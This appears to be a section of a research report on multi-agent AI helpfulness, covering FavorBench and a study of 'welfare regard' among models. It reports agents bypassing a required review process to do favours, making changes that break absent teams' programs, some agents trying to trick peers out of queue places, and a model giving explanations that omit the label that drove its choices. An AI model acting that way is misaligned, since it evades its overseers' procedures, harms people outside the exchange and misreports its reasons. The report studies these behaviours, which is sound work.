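Unlike the agents in these tests, those in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) had no common goal. In the paper's main benchmark, FavorBench, two agents based on the same model share a collection of program files. Each has its own task, score and files. One agent, the requester, can hardly ever finish its task without a change to a file that belongs to the other agent, the owner.

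The owner gains nothing by making the change. It has no joint plan with the requester, does not depend on it for anything, and cannot expect a favour in return because the roles stay the same through a series of 12 tasks. If the owner helps, its behaviour therefore looks like benevolence. The agents were also told to get such changes through a review process, so every favour between them bypassed the intended procedure.

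Choudhury and colleagues call a favour *solicited* if the requester asked the owner for the change, *volunteered* if the owner acted on a request addressed to somebody else, and *spontaneous* if no relevant request came first. Their "volunteered" is narrower than the usual sense because it covers only help on an overheard request, as when Kate hears Dan ask Jon for eggs and buys them herself.

Each series began with two practice tasks. When these were harmless, the results for the other ten tasks were:

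| Model | Tasks with a favour | Solicited | Volunteered | Spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 70% | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60% | 11% | 89% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43% | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29% | 78% | 22% | 0% |

DeepSeek requesters asked the owner directly in only 7% of tasks, yet owners made the change in 60%. Gemini and Claude requesters asked directly much more often, but their requests often failed. Claude requesters asked in 55% of tasks and got the change in about two-fifths of those. With every model, owners seldom refused outright. More often, they approved the change but didn't make it, or did nothing. Such approval helps the requester little and may leave it waiting for the change.

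Choudhury and colleagues recorded no unprompted help across 4,000 tasks. The agents had little opportunity for it, because each received its own task and learned of the other's needs mainly through a message channel both could read. When the requester posted nothing, the owner never stepped in. With DeepSeek, the requester posted nothing in 15% of tasks in one version of the experiment.

In a second benchmark, based on real open-source projects, the four models did favours in 70% of tasks, and 84% of these favours followed a direct request. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did the fewest favours in FavorBench but the most here, in 89% of tasks. How often a model does favours in one setting therefore poorly predicts how often it will do them in another.

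### Overhearing a need and having time to meet it

To find out what favours depend on, the researchers changed FavorBench in several ways, using GPT-6 Luna only:

| Change | Tasks with a favour |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Agents cannot see a shared channel | 20%, all on direct request |
| Agents must not ask each other directly | 61%, all on overheard requests |
| Agents must edit only what their own task needs | 0% |
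| Owner has 8 turns instead of 15 | 43% |
| Owner has 4 turns | 0% |
| Owner has 4 turns and an instruction to help | 87%, nearly all on overheard requests |

Without the shared channel, owners could not overhear requests, so they stopped helping with them. When agents were told not to ask each other for help, requesters obeyed, but owners still read messages meant for others and acted on them. The rule about what an agent could edit stopped the help completely. Owners still finished their own tasks, but requesters could not finish theirs.

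Owners with four turns completed their own tasks 98% of the time but did no favours. When Choudhury and colleagues told them to help if possible, favours returned to the usual level with the same number of turns. The owners therefore had time to help but had put their own work first. The instruction may also have led them to read the channel more closely, so the result does not show whether they had previously ignored the requests or missed them.

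An instruction to cooperate had hardly any effect in DecArena, where a willing agent still had to find out who had the tool. In FavorBench, the owner could read what the requester needed and supply it by editing a file of its own, so it only had to be willing.

### Harm to teams that are not there

Other teams also used the shared files. In half of the counted tasks, the obvious change would help the requester but break an absent team's program. A careful alternative was always available. For example, one requester needed a larger limit on items per page. The owner raised the shared limit from 100 to 1,000 for everybody, when it could have added a separate limit for the requester's program.

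Overall, 44% of favours in these tasks harmed an absent team. When the practice tasks were harmless, the figure was 75% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 50% for GPT-6 Luna. All three did less harm when their practice tasks had included changes that reviewers rejected as harmful. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did no harm after the harmless practice tasks and very little after the others, because it often found the careful alternative.

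The tests available to the agents still passed after a harmful change, so neither agent had any direct sign of the damage. The rules for helping in simulated teams would not have prevented it either, because agents following them consider only the benefits and drawbacks for their own group.

The researchers then tried three ways to reduce the harm, again with GPT-6 Luna and this time only on tasks with such a trap:

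| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 78% | 44% |
| Penalty for harm | 71% | 24% |
| Report listing recent edits when something broke | 83% | 26% |
| Report identifying the edit that broke it | 87% | 21% |

The penalty and both kinds of report each roughly halved the rate of harm, but only the penalty made agents help less. In one matched task, an owner made a harmless change when there was no penalty, but under the penalty approved the change without making it. With either kind of report, agents learned of the damage only after it had happened, and at least a fifth of their favours were still harmful.

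In the real incident of July 2026, which Wu and colleagues cite as a warning, the agents also acted partly out of an inclination to help their peers.

### Comfort, offers and places in a queue

An owner in FavorBench usually had turns to spare. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested whether models would also help at a loss to themselves. They define welfare regard as a tendency to consider the good or harm one may do to others, for those others' own sake. They tested Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

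In one experiment, a model is working on a coding task when another agent posts on a shared channel that it is struggling with a difficult mathematical proof. The post is something between a hint and a complaint, so the model has to decide for itself whether to help and how. Gemini 3.1 Pro offered practical help in 29% of sessions, more than any other model. Kimi K3 was the most likely to offer comfort or praise, and Grok 4.3 never did.

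Models gave more comfort to agents they were in charge of. Across Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, models comforted a struggling peer in 14% of sessions and an agent working under them in 43%. Cassel and colleagues suggest that a manager may have a sense of responsibility that a peer lacks. However, the peer was stuck on a proof, while the subordinate had received insulting comments on its work, and insults might call for more comfort regardless of who was in charge.

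In another experiment, a model sharing a queue for computing time had just enough capacity to finish its jobs before a deadline. A second agent then arrived and could run nothing unless the model paused or cancelled some of those jobs. Grok gave up places most readily, followed by GPT-5.5, although neither offered a peer much comfort. Across the experiments, Claude was more generous with comfort than with resources, and GPT was the reverse, so kind words are a poor guide to whether a model will make a sacrifice. Requests are good evidence of need only when the agent making them is honest, and some agents that did not get a place tried to trick the model into giving one up. The model usually recognised the trick.

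Cassel and colleagues studied in more detail how the drawbacks of helping affect whether Claude helps. They had it monitor conversations between agents and told it how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it stepped in to stop hostile language. In three of the six conversations, Claude always stepped in when the number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. In the other three conversations, the number made no difference.

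In a further test, Claude had to choose between continuing its own task and abandoning it to help a peer. It continued its own task when the peer expressed at most moderate distress, but was very likely to help a peer that said it had been "completely stuck" for hours. That message conveys greater need but also sounds more like a request, so Claude may have been responding to the distress or just to a clearer hint.

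Help also depended on who the recipient appeared to be. In a resource-sharing experiment, Claude shared 51% of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time with the real Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Claude seldom mentioned the label when explaining its choices. It usually said that sharing was efficient, or that it had not shared because it needed to focus on its own task. Gemini also favoured its own family, whereas Grok treated other Grok models worse. When the peer was struggling with a proof, Claude showed almost no preference for its own family.

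These results do not show that any model cares about another. Cassel and colleagues point out that a model may be following human manners, avoiding anything that resembles distress, or treating other agents as it has learned to treat users.

### Too little help and too much

Two models took part in both of the benchmarks that seem to disagree:

| Model | Initiative tests passed | FavorBench tasks with a favour |
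|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 55% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8% | 70% |

The order of the models reverses between the two columns, which suggests that the results don't reflect how helpful a model is in general. The models reasoned more in FavorBench than in the initiative tests, which might account for part of the difference. However, in the tests by Wu and colleagues, more reasoning raised Sonnet's initiative score by only 6 points.

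A likelier explanation is how the helper learns of the need. In the initiative tests, nobody mentions the need, and the model can discover it only by opening an email or a colleague's list that its own work does not require. In FavorBench, the requester usually describes the change it needs on a channel that the owner reads. GPT-6 Luna appears to act readily on needs it is shown but to be poor at looking for them. The other findings fit this explanation. Models in the initiative tests nearly always acted once they had noticed a need, and owners in FavorBench did far fewer favours when they could not see the channel.

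The benchmarks also penalize different errors. Each initiative test contains a need that somebody ought to meet, so a model can fail by doing too little but not by being too eager. In FavorBench, every favour departs from the intended procedure, even if it harms nobody, so an agent can err only by helping. An agent that met every need it came across would therefore do well on the initiative tests and badly on FavorBench.

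Neither benchmark measures needless spontaneous help, where an agent notices a need by itself and acts on it even though someone else is already dealing with it or the partner does not want help.
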